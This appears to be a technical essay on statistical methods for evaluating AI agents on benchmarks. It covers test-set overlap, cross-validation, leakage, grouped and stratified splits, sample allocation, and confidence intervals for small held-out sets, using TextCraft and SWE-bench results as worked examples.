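These test sets overlap, so they are not independent evidence. When more than half the tasks are held out, as they are here, any two test sets must share some tasks, however large the pool is. Two sets of 35 questions from a pool of 50 share at least 20, and 24.5 on average. The splits described here are therefore an exception to the manual page for scikit-learn's *ShuffleSplit*, according to which test sets from different random splits may overlap but are very likely to be separate when the dataset is large.

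Ten such splits would give 350 results, but from only 50 questions. Treating the 350 as independent would suggest a standard error of about 1.9 points for an agent with a 14% success rate. The standard error is actually about 5 points when the average is used to estimate how the agent would do on similar questions outside the pool. More splits bring the average closer to the result for the 50 questions, but they can't show how the agent would do on others.

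In *cross-validation*, the researcher divides the 50 questions into five groups of ten, called *folds*. They build an agent from four folds and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each fold has been used for testing once. The result covers all 50 questions equally, so it no longer depends on which ones were held out. It still depends somewhat on chance, because the way the questions are grouped determines what each agent learns from.

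With Gharzeddine and Saab's summaries, this would take only 100 attempts, compared with 50 for their single split. They could attempt each of the 50 questions once without summaries, reuse the successful attempts in every fold that needs them, and then make one test attempt per question. EMMA couldn't reuse attempts across folds. Each training task can change the agent that attempts the next one, so every fold would need its own training.

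Cross-validation also changes what the success rate measures. Each of the five agents learns from 40 questions instead of 15 and has different summaries, so the average describes a way of building agents rather than any single agent that someone could use. If agents still improve quickly with more training tasks, the average will also understate what an agent built from all 50 could do, as scikit-learn's guide warns.

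The five folds are also not independent experiments, since any two of the agents share 30 of their 40 training questions. *Leave-one-out*, the extreme version, builds 50 nearly identical agents from 49 questions each and takes the most compute. The guide recommends five or ten folds, citing the empirical evidence and the view of most authors.

Researchers in language processing had a similar debate before language-model agents became common. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retested nine programs that label words by part of speech. Each had achieved the best result of its time on the field's usual split, but some of the rankings did not hold up reliably on random splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits for comparing systems. Søgaard and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2021) that random splits are also too optimistic,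 because shuffling makes the test data resemble the training data more than new data would. They preferred several independent test sets or, failing that, splits that deliberately make the training and test data differ.

Both arguments apply to agent benchmarks. Averaging over random splits makes the result depend less on which tasks happen to be held out, but it doesn't help when similar tasks keep ending up in both the training and held-out sets.

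### Related tasks on both sides

*Leakage* occurs when information about the held-out tasks influences how the agent is built. Testing on the training tasks themselves is the extreme case, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest how much it can inflate the success rate. With the model MiniMax-M3, their agent's procedures raised its success rate from 35% to 60% on the 20 software-repair tasks the procedures came from. On 30 new repair tasks, the same kind of procedures raised it only from 40.0% to 45.6%. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since the 60% is also the best of several rounds.

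Partial leakage is harder to see, because two tasks can have different identifiers and still share most of their solution. AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday errands, has three variants of each scenario. If someone picked 30% of its tasks at random for training, about half of the held-out tasks would have at least one other variant of their scenario in the training set. An agent that had stored the steps for one variant would easily solve the others. AppWorld's official split avoids this by keeping the variants of each scenario together.

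TextCraft's recipes overlap in a different way, because one recipe's product may be an ingredient in another. A recipe of depth 3 has an item of depth 2 among its ingredients. Gharzeddine and Saab split each depth separately, so a recipe held out at depth 2 could also be one step of a training recipe at depth 3. This doesn't matter if the agent sees only summaries from its own depth. But an agent attempting the 11 recipes of depth 4 with summaries from shallower recipes might already have the steps for making some of the ingredients.

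Whether the overlap counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. The overlap is what the test is meant to measure if the claim is that summaries help an agent reuse known parts in longer recipes, but it inflates the result if the claim is that the agent can work out unfamiliar recipes.

Software repair raises the same question. Yan and colleagues' 30 new repair tasks come from SWE-bench, which draws on only 12 repositories, or software projects. The tasks therefore can't each come from a different repository, although Yan and colleagues say they do and call them the hardest case for transfer for that reason. At least six of the 20 training tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, according to the paper's list of how the agent grouped its notes. Yan and colleagues may mean that each task uses a different snapshot of a project's code, which would be true.

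The distinction matters because an agent could learn where Django keeps its database code and use that knowledge on another Django bug. The improvement is only five more successes in 90 attempts, so a little of this knowledge could account for it. This doesn't show that it did, and Yan and colleagues' method tries to remove such details from the notes.

Niu and colleagues prevent some leakage with a program that rejects any prompt or procedure EMMA writes if it contains the answer to the training task or copies a 15-word passage from the task. This keeps the agent from memorising whole tasks, but a general method learned from one variant can still make the next variant much easier than a new task.

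### Keeping related tasks together

The remedy is a *grouped split*, which puts all the tasks from one group, such as a scenario, repository or company, on the same side. scikit-learn's guide uses the example of medical data with several samples from each patient. A program trained on some of a patient's samples might learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease, so all of that patient's samples have to stay together. The library can make the split automatically if the researcher labels each item with its group.

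ALFWorld's unseen rooms and AppWorld's challenge tasks are grouped splits that come with the benchmarks. Averaged over five language models, EMMA completed 84.2% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 73.8% of the challenge tasks, which need unfamiliar apps. The apps may not explain the whole drop, because the challenge tasks may be harder in other ways. ACE, a rival method that builds up a written playbook, did better on the challenge tasks with Claude Opus 5, completing 88.0% of them compared with 83.3% of the normal tasks.

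Grouping makes the split less even. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so whichever side gets Django gets most of the pool. In scikit-learn's example, three patients with three, three and four samples produce test sets of three, three and four. Scikit-learn can also try to balance the types of task while keeping the groups whole, as researchers balance TextCraft by depth, but with a few large groups a good balance may not exist.

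Holding out whole groups also makes the success rate vary more from split to split. Suppose the 50 financial questions covered ten companies, with five questions each, and an agent could answer every question about two companies and none about the other eight. Its success rate over the pool would be 20%. If the researcher shuffled the questions individually and held out 35, the standard deviation between splits would be 3.7 points. Holding out seven whole companies would raise it to 8.7 points, because the success rate could only be 0%, 14% or 29%, depending on how many of the two companies were in the test. There would also be only 120 possible splits, compared with 2.25 trillion. Confidence intervals are wider too, because results within a group tend to be correlated.

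Sometimes the tasks can't be grouped sensibly. Many Minecraft recipes need planks or sticks, so grouping all recipes that share an ingredient could put most of TextCraft in one group. The researcher could instead group only near-copies, such as the same item in different colours, and accept that some basic ingredients will appear in both sets. Or they could keep the ordinary split and report success separately for held-out tasks with and without a closely related training task. If the two success rates are similar, leakage probably contributed little, although in a small held-out set each rate may be based on only a few tasks.

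Whether a grouped split is the right choice depends on what the agent will be used for. A company that wants an agent to fix bugs in its own software will keep using it on the same code, so a test on unfamiliar repositories could underestimate how useful it would be. An ordinary shuffle of the company's past bugs would be closer to the real work, as long as no bug appeared twice. Someone who claims that an agent can repair software in general should hold out whole repositories.

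## Stratifying by difficulty or recipe depth

Stratifying spreads each kind of task over both sides of the split, whereas a grouped split keeps related tasks on one side. Each kind is a *stratum*, a group of tasks that share a known property, such as recipe depth in TextCraft or the subject of an exam question.

Researchers use the word "stratified" for three different practices, which they can combine or use alone.

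| Practice | What the researcher does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional splitting | Holds out the same share of every stratum | A held-out set with the same mix as the pool |
| Separate reporting | Gives a success rate for each stratum | Seeing where the agent fails |
| Unequal sampling | Tests a larger share of some strata than of others | Enough tasks from a rare stratum, or a more precise average |

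Gharzeddine and Saab do the first two with TextCraft, except that they hold out every depth-4 recipe, so these recipes are slightly more common in the held-out set than in the pool.

### Splitting every depth in the same proportion

To make a proportional split, the researcher shuffles each stratum separately and holds out the same fraction of each, as Niu and colleagues did with their categories of reasoning problems. Suppose the researcher can test an agent on only 50 of TextCraft's 419 recipes. TextCraft has 291 recipes of depth 2, 117 of depth 3 and 11 of depth 4, so their shares of the 50 are 34.7, 14.0 and 1.3, which round to 35, 14 and 1.

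If the researcher instead shuffles all 419 together and takes 50, the number of depth-4 recipes is left to chance.

| Depth-4 recipes among the 50 | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 or more | 13% |

In about a quarter of draws, the test has no depth-4 recipe at all, and nobody could tell from the overall success rate.

The general formula for the overall rate is a weighted average:

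overall success rate = *W*₂*p*₂ + *W*₃*p*₃ + *W*₄*p*₄

Here *p*₂ is the measured success rate at depth 2, and *W*₂ is depth 2's share of the pool, 291/419. The other terms are defined the same way. If the held-out set has exactly the pool's mix of depths, the estimate equals total successes divided by total held-out tasks, so no explicit weighting is needed.

A researcher who split the tasks with a plain shuffle can still apply the weights afterwards, which corrects for a test set that happens to contain too many easy recipes. But this doesn't work for a stratum with no tasks in the test set, because it has no success rate to multiply.

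### The average depends on the mix

ReAct solved 94.3% of the held-out recipes at depth 2, 82.5% at depth 3 and 45.5% at depth 4. The average over all 296 held-out recipes is 89.2%, compared with 74.1% when each depth counts equally, because 203 of the recipes have depth 2. Weighting each depth by its share of the pool gives slightly more, 89.7%, because depth 4 makes up less of the pool than of the held-out set.

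All of these are correct averages of the same results. The 89.7% estimates success on a recipe picked at random from the pool, while the 74.1% gives four-level crafting as much weight as two-level crafting, although four-level recipes are much rarer. The choice of average also affects the gaps between methods.

| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average over held-out recipes | Average over depths |
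|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 94.3% | 82.5% | 45.5% | 89.2% | 74.1% |
| Gen-Cyc | 93.9% | 71.5% | 36.4% | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| DepDAG | 88.0% | 61.0% | 36.4% | 78.6% | 61.8% |
| Spec-Cyc | 85.2% | 50.4% | 15.2% | 73.0% | 50.3% |

ReAct leads Gen-Cyc by 3.7 points in one average and by 6.8 in the other. The methods rank in the same order under both averages because no method in the table beats a higher-ranked one at any depth.

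The order can also change. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 100 TextCraft recipes and reported success rates at each depth and overall. These rates are consistent with 31 recipes of depth 1, 41 of depth 2, 25 of depth 3 and only 3 of depth 4.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average over recipes | Average over depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
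| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 93% | 72% | 33% | 85% | 72% |

Qwen3-32B does worse than o3 at every depth except 4, where it solved one recipe and o3 solved none. That one recipe puts Qwen3-32B ahead when the depths are weighted equally, so an equal-weight average is a poor headline figure when one stratum is tiny.

Many papers report only an overall success rate. *Multi²* (2026) describes the official TextCraft evaluation as 200 tasks of depths 2 to 4, scored by a single success rate. If those 200 have the same mix of depths as the pool of 419, only about five have depth 4, and an agent could fail all five and still score 97%.

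Reporting the strata separately solves this problem, but some of the rates are then based on very few tasks. Depth 4 has only 11 recipes, so each one changes the success rate of a single run by 9.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 5 successes out of 11 is about 21% to 72%. ReAct's mean of 45.5% and standard deviation of 14.8 points over three runs are possible only if it succeeded on 3, 5 and 7 of the same 11 recipes.

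With only three recipes, it's even easier to read too much into a result. Xi and colleagues credit one of their own models with "a unique robustness at maximum complexity" because it scored 33% at depth 4, which means it solved one of the three recipes. Three other models also solved one, including Qwen3-8B, which solved only 74% of the recipes overall.

It's best to publish the number of successes and tasks in each stratum, so readers can see how small each stratum is and calculate the average success rate for any mix of strata.

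### How much precision stratifying adds

A proportional split also makes the overall success rate more precise, because the mix of easy and hard tasks no longer varies by chance.

Suppose an agent attempts each task once. If the test is a simple random sample of *n* tasks and the overall success rate is *p*, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The numerator splits into two parts:

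*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²

Σ means a sum over the strata, and *h* indexes them. The first sum is the variance within strata, which arises because some recipes of the same depth succeed and others fail. The second is the variance between strata, which comes from their different success rates.

In a stratified test, stratum *h* has *n*ₕ tasks, so the variance of its measured rate is *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ. The overall rate multiplies each stratum's rate by *W*ₕ, which multiplies its variance by *W*ₕ². Under proportional allocation *n*ₕ equals *nW*ₕ, so one *W*ₕ cancels:

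variance = Σ *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/(*nW*ₕ) = (1/*n*) Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)

Stratifying leaves only the variance within strata. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses the same decomposition to justify stratifying search queries before grading the results.

For ReAct, with the pool's mix of depths, the variance within depths is 0.0842 and the variance between them is 0.0080, for a total of 0.0922. Stratifying by depth removes the variance between depths, which is about 9% of the total. The standard error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls by only about 5%. On a test of 50 recipes, it would fall from 4.3 percentage points to 4.1, about the same gain as testing five more recipes.

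The gain is small because depth 4, the stratum that differs most from the others, contains less than 3% of the recipes. If the three depths were equally common, the variance between them would be 23% of the total, and stratifying would reduce the standard error by about 12%.

The gain in precision from stratifying is modest. To halve the standard error, the strata have to account for three-quarters of the variance. Two equally common strata would need success rates of about 93% and 7%, so a task's stratum would almost determine whether the agent solves it. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that proportional stratifying does not improve precision if accuracy is the same in every stratum.

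Much larger gains are possible when the strata are based on good predictions of success. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy from a small number of labelled images. They used the confidence of the classifier, or of a stronger model, to predict whether the classifier would be right about each image, and grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they needed about a tenth as many labels as with random sampling. On another dataset they saved no labels, because the predictions hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

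An agent researcher could form strata in the same way from earlier agents' results, but with only 50 or 100 tasks, ten strata would have a few tasks each. For TextCraft, stratifying by depth is useful mainly because the mix of depths is known and each depth has its own success rate, with the 5% improvement a smaller benefit.

### Testing more tasks from some strata

A 50-recipe test set that matches the benchmark's mix of depths has one recipe of depth 4, so the success rate at that depth can only be 0% or 100%. A researcher who cares about deep recipes would do better to include all 11 depth-4 recipes and divide the other 39 places between depths 2 and 3.

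The overall rate is then the average of the rates at each depth, weighted by that depth's share of the pool. With 20, 19 and 11 recipes, ReAct's expected unweighted success rate is only 79%, because the test has a much larger share of hard recipes than the pool. Weighting brings the figure back to 89.7%. This is equivalent to counting each tested recipe of depth 2 as 14.6 recipes and each recipe of depth 4 as one.

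*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses equal sampling to check how well a language model grades answers. For each type of score, the check takes 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly over the grades so that borderline cases are well represented. The results are not reweighted to match the original mix of grades, so the paper warns that they describe the grader's reliability on that sample, not on the answers it ordinarily grades.

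Equal sampling is useful for comparing strata, but it can make the overall rate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to choose which model answers to check by hand, points out that equal sampling can take too many answers from small strata and too few from the strata that contain most of the answers.

*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of tasks. Each stratum gets tasks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results, which is √[*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)] for single pass-or-fail attempts with success rate *p*ₕ. Large strata with success rates near 50% therefore get the most tasks. A stratum that the agent nearly always passes needs fewer because its results vary little.

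The next table compares three ways of choosing 50 recipes, using ReAct's success rates and the pool's mix. The standard errors treat the recipes as a sample from a larger population of similar recipes.

| Allocation | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Standard error, overall | Standard error, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 35 | 14 | 1 | 4.1 points | 50 points |
| Neyman | 29 | 19 | 2 | 4.0 points | 35 points |
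| Nearly equal, with all of depth 4 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4.4 points | 15 points |

For the overall success rate, nearly equal allocation is slightly less precise than a simple random sample, which has a standard error of 4.3 points. Nearly equal allocation has a standard error 0.3 points higher than proportional allocation, but it makes the depth-4 rate more than three times as precise. Neyman allocation barely improves either rate.

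The other drawback of Neyman allocation is that the researcher has to know the success rates before the test. Fogliato and colleagues found that it could do worse than a simple random sample when they estimated the variances badly. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to a stratum in which the classifier seemed sure to be right but often wasn't. They recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated.

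One remedy is a pilot test. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, first tries each model on 5% of every stratum and uses the results to allocate the remaining tests. In TextCraft, 5% would be about 15 recipes at depth 2 and half a recipe at depth 4. Since ReAct solves 94.3% of the depth-2 recipes, it would have a 41% chance of passing all 15. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula, applied literally, would allocate no further tests to depth 2, the largest stratum.

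The allocation procedure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this by setting a lower limit on the estimated variance and a minimum number of samples per stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the allocation after every result. It draws a variance for each stratum from the values that are plausible given the results so far, then takes the next sample from the stratum with the largest expected gain under those variances. A stratum with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method keeps sampling it until that range narrows.

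*ReLE* also divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of the cost per task. Deeper recipes cost more because they take more tool calls. ReAct's successful episodes averaged 7.4 calls at depth 2, 16.0 at depth 3 and 23.4 at depth 4. If cost is proportional to these numbers, the best shares for the three depths are about 67%, 30% and 3%, which is almost the pool's own mix, because the extra cost of deep recipes offsets most of the reason to test more of them.

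The allocation should also be final before the main test. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, recommends sampling separately by domain and difficulty, and allows allocation by estimated variance only if the estimates come from pilot data. Otherwise a researcher could keep adding tasks from whichever stratum was going well. If each agent had its own best allocation, the agents would face different tasks and be harder to compare.

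### Whether the label tracks difficulty for the agent

Stratifying by difficulty assumes that the labels match how hard the tasks are for the agent. People usually write the labels, and agents don't always have trouble with the same tasks as people.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions whose writers labelled them by level, from "undergrad - hard" to "expert". In a NIST study, Keller and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 22 language models. The median difficulty was almost the same at every level, so the labels were little help in predicting which questions the models would get wrong. The researchers suggest that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

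Chemistry questions, however, were clearly harder for the models than physics or biology questions, so stratifying GPQA-Diamond by subject would make the average more precise than stratifying by the writers' labels. A label that only weakly predicts success does no harm in a proportional split, but reporting results separately for each label gives several similar success rates, each less certain than the overall rate. Chance differences between them can then be mistaken for real ones.

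*GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) similarly found that older models' scores on questions from China's university entrance exam correlated little with the questions' difficulty ratings.

Recipe depth is a more promising label, because the environment determines how many levels of items the agent has to craft. Success falls steadily with depth for ReAct with gpt-4o-mini, but Gharzeddine and Saab's results for Gen-Cyc with summaries show that the pattern depends on the model. In the next table, the executor is the model that acts and the router is the model that picks the next subtask.

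| Executor | Router | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini | 93.8% | 69.5% | 48.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | gpt-4o-mini | 99.7% | 95.5% | 100% |
| gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the stronger executor, the agent did better at depth 4 than at depth 3. One reason may be the limit on tool calls, which is 100 at depth 4 and 50 at depth 3. Because depth and the limit change together, the success rates don't isolate the effect of depth. When both models are strong, the success rate is 100% at every depth, so stratifying by depth has no variance to remove.

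Reporting each depth separately can also reveal problems in the tasks. Six of the 20 models that Xi and colleagues tested solved every recipe at depths 1 and 2 but exactly 21 of the 25 at depth 3. Results for each recipe would show whether all six failed on the same four. If they did, the cause may be a fault in those recipes or a limit on the number of turns, rather than the recipes' depth.

Most agent benchmarks have no equivalent of recipe depth, and a task's apparent length can be misleading. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures the depth of computer-terminal tasks in turns, using agents' runs. Of 35 existing tasks, 26 had a depth of 1, the lowest possible, while new tasks built from the same starting environments all had a depth of at least 20. Counting a task's parts would have been a poor substitute for this measurement, because the new tasks have at most six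 parts each, yet 44 of the 54 that the test agent solved had a depth of 40 or more.

### Selecting tasks by past pass rate

A researcher can measure difficulty without labels by using the share of earlier agents that solved each task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes saving money by testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

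The reasoning resembles Neyman allocation. In a standard statistical model of test questions, a task's information about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of solving it, which is highest when *p* is 50%. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't help rank them.

Ndzomga tested the filter on eight agent benchmarks, using some agents' results to select tasks and then ranking other agents on those tasks. Ndzomga compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

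| Tasks selected | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of 30% to 70% | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

All the methods used the same number of tasks. Stratifying by difficulty beat random selection, but it did worse than the filter because it forced the test to include very hard tasks that nearly every agent failed.

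The filter preserves the ranking but changes the score. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard tasks. Agents A, B and C all solve every easy task but differ on the others.

| Agent | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Score on all 100 | Score on the medium tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 68% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 84% | 80% |

The filter ranks A and B correctly but widens the gap between them from 6 points to 20. It also hides C's advantage over B, because that advantage is entirely on tasks that no earlier agent could solve. Stratified estimation would keep some hard and easy tasks and weight them, so it could still estimate the full score.

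Ndzomga therefore advises reporting rankings from the filtered tasks rather than raw scores. Anyone who needs a score should predict the full-benchmark score by regression and give an interval. The benchmark's operators should also rerun the full set after a large jump in capability, because the jump can make the old selection obsolete.

On small benchmarks, the filter may leave very few tasks. It keeps 21 of 50 software-repair tasks and 15 of 45 research-reproduction tasks. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fall in the range, and Ndzomga considers the method unsuitable there. The method also needs results from at least five to ten earlier agents on the full benchmark. Even if the rank correlation is high across agents of very different ability, the ranking may misorder agents of similar ability, which are often the ones a researcher wants to compare.

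### Training on shallow recipes and testing on deeper ones

Depth can also separate the training set from the held-out set. In *Think Once, Act Fast*, Lai, Li and Liu (2026) train on 200 TextCraft tasks of depths 2 to 4, then test separately on 150 other tasks of the same depths and 150 tasks of depths 5 and 6. Synthetic recipes let them go deeper than Minecraft does and still have plenty of tasks. All the tasks use the same items and crafting rules, so the deeper test differs mainly in the length of the recipe chains.

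A proportional split estimates how well an agent does on new tasks like the ones used to build it, while a split by depth tests whether its ability extends to longer tasks. The two results can be very different, and their average would not measure either ability.

| Agent | Depths 2 to 4 | Depths 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 55% |
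| StartLux-27B, without training tasks | 100% | 63% |
| StartLux-27B, with modules written by Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 71% |

The second test, which uses deeper recipes, is more informative for current models. It separates these agents by up to 27 points, while the first test can't distinguish any of them.

Most of the drop, however, probably reflects the difficulty of longer recipes rather than a failure to transfer what the agent learned in training. In the fourth row, StartLux-27B, a model that picks the next action from a list, made no use of the training tasks and still fell from 100% to 63%. Transfer is better measured by comparing the same model at the same depth with and without training. In the last row, Qwen3.8-27B had used the training tasks to write guidance, memory programs and predictions of what each action would do. These modules raised StartLux-27B's success at depths 5 and 6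 by 8 points, or 12 tasks out of 150. Modules written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised it by only two tasks.

Gharzeddine and Saab's results at depth 4 may include a small test of the same kind, if the summaries for that depth came from shallower recipes. With gpt-4o-mini in every role, Gen-Cyc's success rate rose from 36.4% without summaries to 48.5% with them, or from an average of 4 recipes out of 11 to 5.3.

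## Computing a confidence interval for one success rate

Spec-Cyc solved 5 of the 35 held-out Finance-Agent questions in a single run, a success rate of 14.3%. Those two counts are enough to compute a confidence interval if the agent attempted each task once and the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. The intervals in this section are for generalised accuracy, so they treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population.

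### The textbook interval

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of solving a task from that population. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, a single result has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add, so the number of successes in *n* tasks has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get the success rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

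By the *central limit theorem*, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Since nobody knows *p*, the textbook method substitutes the observed success rate, *p̂*:

95% interval = *p̂* ± 1.96 √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* ]

For 5 successes out of 35, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points and the interval is 2.7% to 25.9%.

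The substitution causes trouble when successes or failures are rare. If an agent fails all 11 tasks, *p̂* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly rules out every success rate above 0%, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 11 tasks about 31% of the time. Similarly, an agent that passes all 11 gets an interval from 100% to 100%. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the *t*-distribution, as some researchers do when they have few results, doesn't help here because that number is multiplied by a standard error of 0.

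The interval can also include impossible values. With summaries, Spec-Cyc solved 2 of the 11 TextCraft recipes of depth 4, for which the formula gives an interval of −4.6% to 41.0%. The lower limit is negative for one or two successes in 11 tasks, and for one to three successes in 35 tasks.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.) Its examples include a 20-question test in which models spell words using 26 tools, one for each letter, and a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

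More generally, the intervals miss the true value too often. For an agent with a true success rate of 10%, tested on 11 tasks, the textbook interval contains the true rate only 68% of the time.

### Three intervals for small held-out sets

The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids the substitution. It consists of every possible true rate *p* for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself:

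|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval. For *x* successes in *n* tasks:

centre = (*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96/(*n* + 3.84) × √[ *x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96 ]

The constants come from 1.96² = 3.84; 1.92 is half of that and 0.96 is a quarter. The centre is the success rate the agent would have had with about two more successes and two more failures, so it is always closer to 50% than the observed rate.

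For 5 of 35, the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Centre: 6.92/38.84 | 17.82% |
| Inside the root: 5 × 30/35 + 0.96 | 5.246 |
| Square root | 2.290 |
| Half-width: 1.96 × 2.290/38.84 | 11.56% |
| Interval: 17.82% ± 11.56% | 6.3% to 29.4% |

The Wilson interval is about as wide as the textbook one but lies 3.5 percentage points higher. This is better because the textbook interval includes a true success rate of 3% and leaves out 27%. An agent with a true rate of 3% would solve five or more of the 35 questions only 0.4% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 27% would solve five or fewer about 6% of the time.

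The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses exact probabilities instead of the normal distribution. Its lower limit is the true rate at which an agent would have a 2.5% chance of solving *x* or more tasks. Its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving *x* or fewer. The limits can be written with the *beta distribution*, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

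lower limit = *B*(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper limit = *B*(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

*B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a fraction *q* of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* lies. The lower limit is 0% if there are no successes, and the upper limit is 100% if there are no failures.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that every true rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates this with the results. The outcome, called the *posterior*, is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%:

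lower limit = *B*(0.025; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper limit = *B*(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1)

Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't have that interpretation.

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 25.9% | 0% to 28.5% | 0.2% to 26.5% |
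| 2 of 11 | −4.6% to 41.0% | 5.1% to 47.7% | 2.3% to 51.8% | 5.5% to 48.4% |
| 5 of 35 | 2.7% to 25.9% | 6.3% to 29.4% | 4.8% to 30.3% | 6.4% to 29.5% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% to 100% | 74.1% to 100% | 71.5% to 100% | 73.5% to 99.8% |

The Wilson and beta intervals are nearly the same. The beta interval leaves out 0% and 100% even when the agent fails or passes every task, because it always cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end.

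The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular rates. With 11 tasks and a true rate of 1.6%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single success puts the lower limit just above 1.6%.

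Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide for ordinary use. Clopper–Pearson's guarantee justifies the extra width when an interval that is too narrow could do harm, for example when someone wants an upper limit on how often an agent deletes the wrong file.

The Python library SciPy computes all three intervals. For 5 of 35, `binomtest(5, 35).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson interval, and changing `"wilson"` to `"exact"` gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. `beta(6, 31).interval(0.95)` gives the Bayesian interval.

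### How wide the interval is with 11 to 500 tasks

The next table gives Wilson intervals for six sizes of held-out set. At each size, the success counts are those closest to rates of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Tasks | Example | Near 10% | Near 50% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | TextCraft, depth 4 | 1 solved: 2% to 38% | 6 solved: 28% to 79% | 10 solved: 62% to 98% |
| 35 | Finance-Agent | 4 solved: 5% to 26% | 18 solved: 36% to 67% | 31 solved: 74% to 95% |
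| 82 | TextCraft, depth 3 | 8 solved: 5% to 18% | 41 solved: 39% to 61% | 74 solved: 82% to 95% |
| 134 | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 13 solved: 6% to 16% | 67 solved: 42% to 58% | 121 solved: 84% to 94% |
| 203 | TextCraft, depth 2 | 20 solved: 6% to 15% | 102 solved: 43% to 57% | 183 solved: 85% to 94% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 50 solved: 8% to 13% | 250 solved: 46% to 54% | 450 solved: 87% to 92% |

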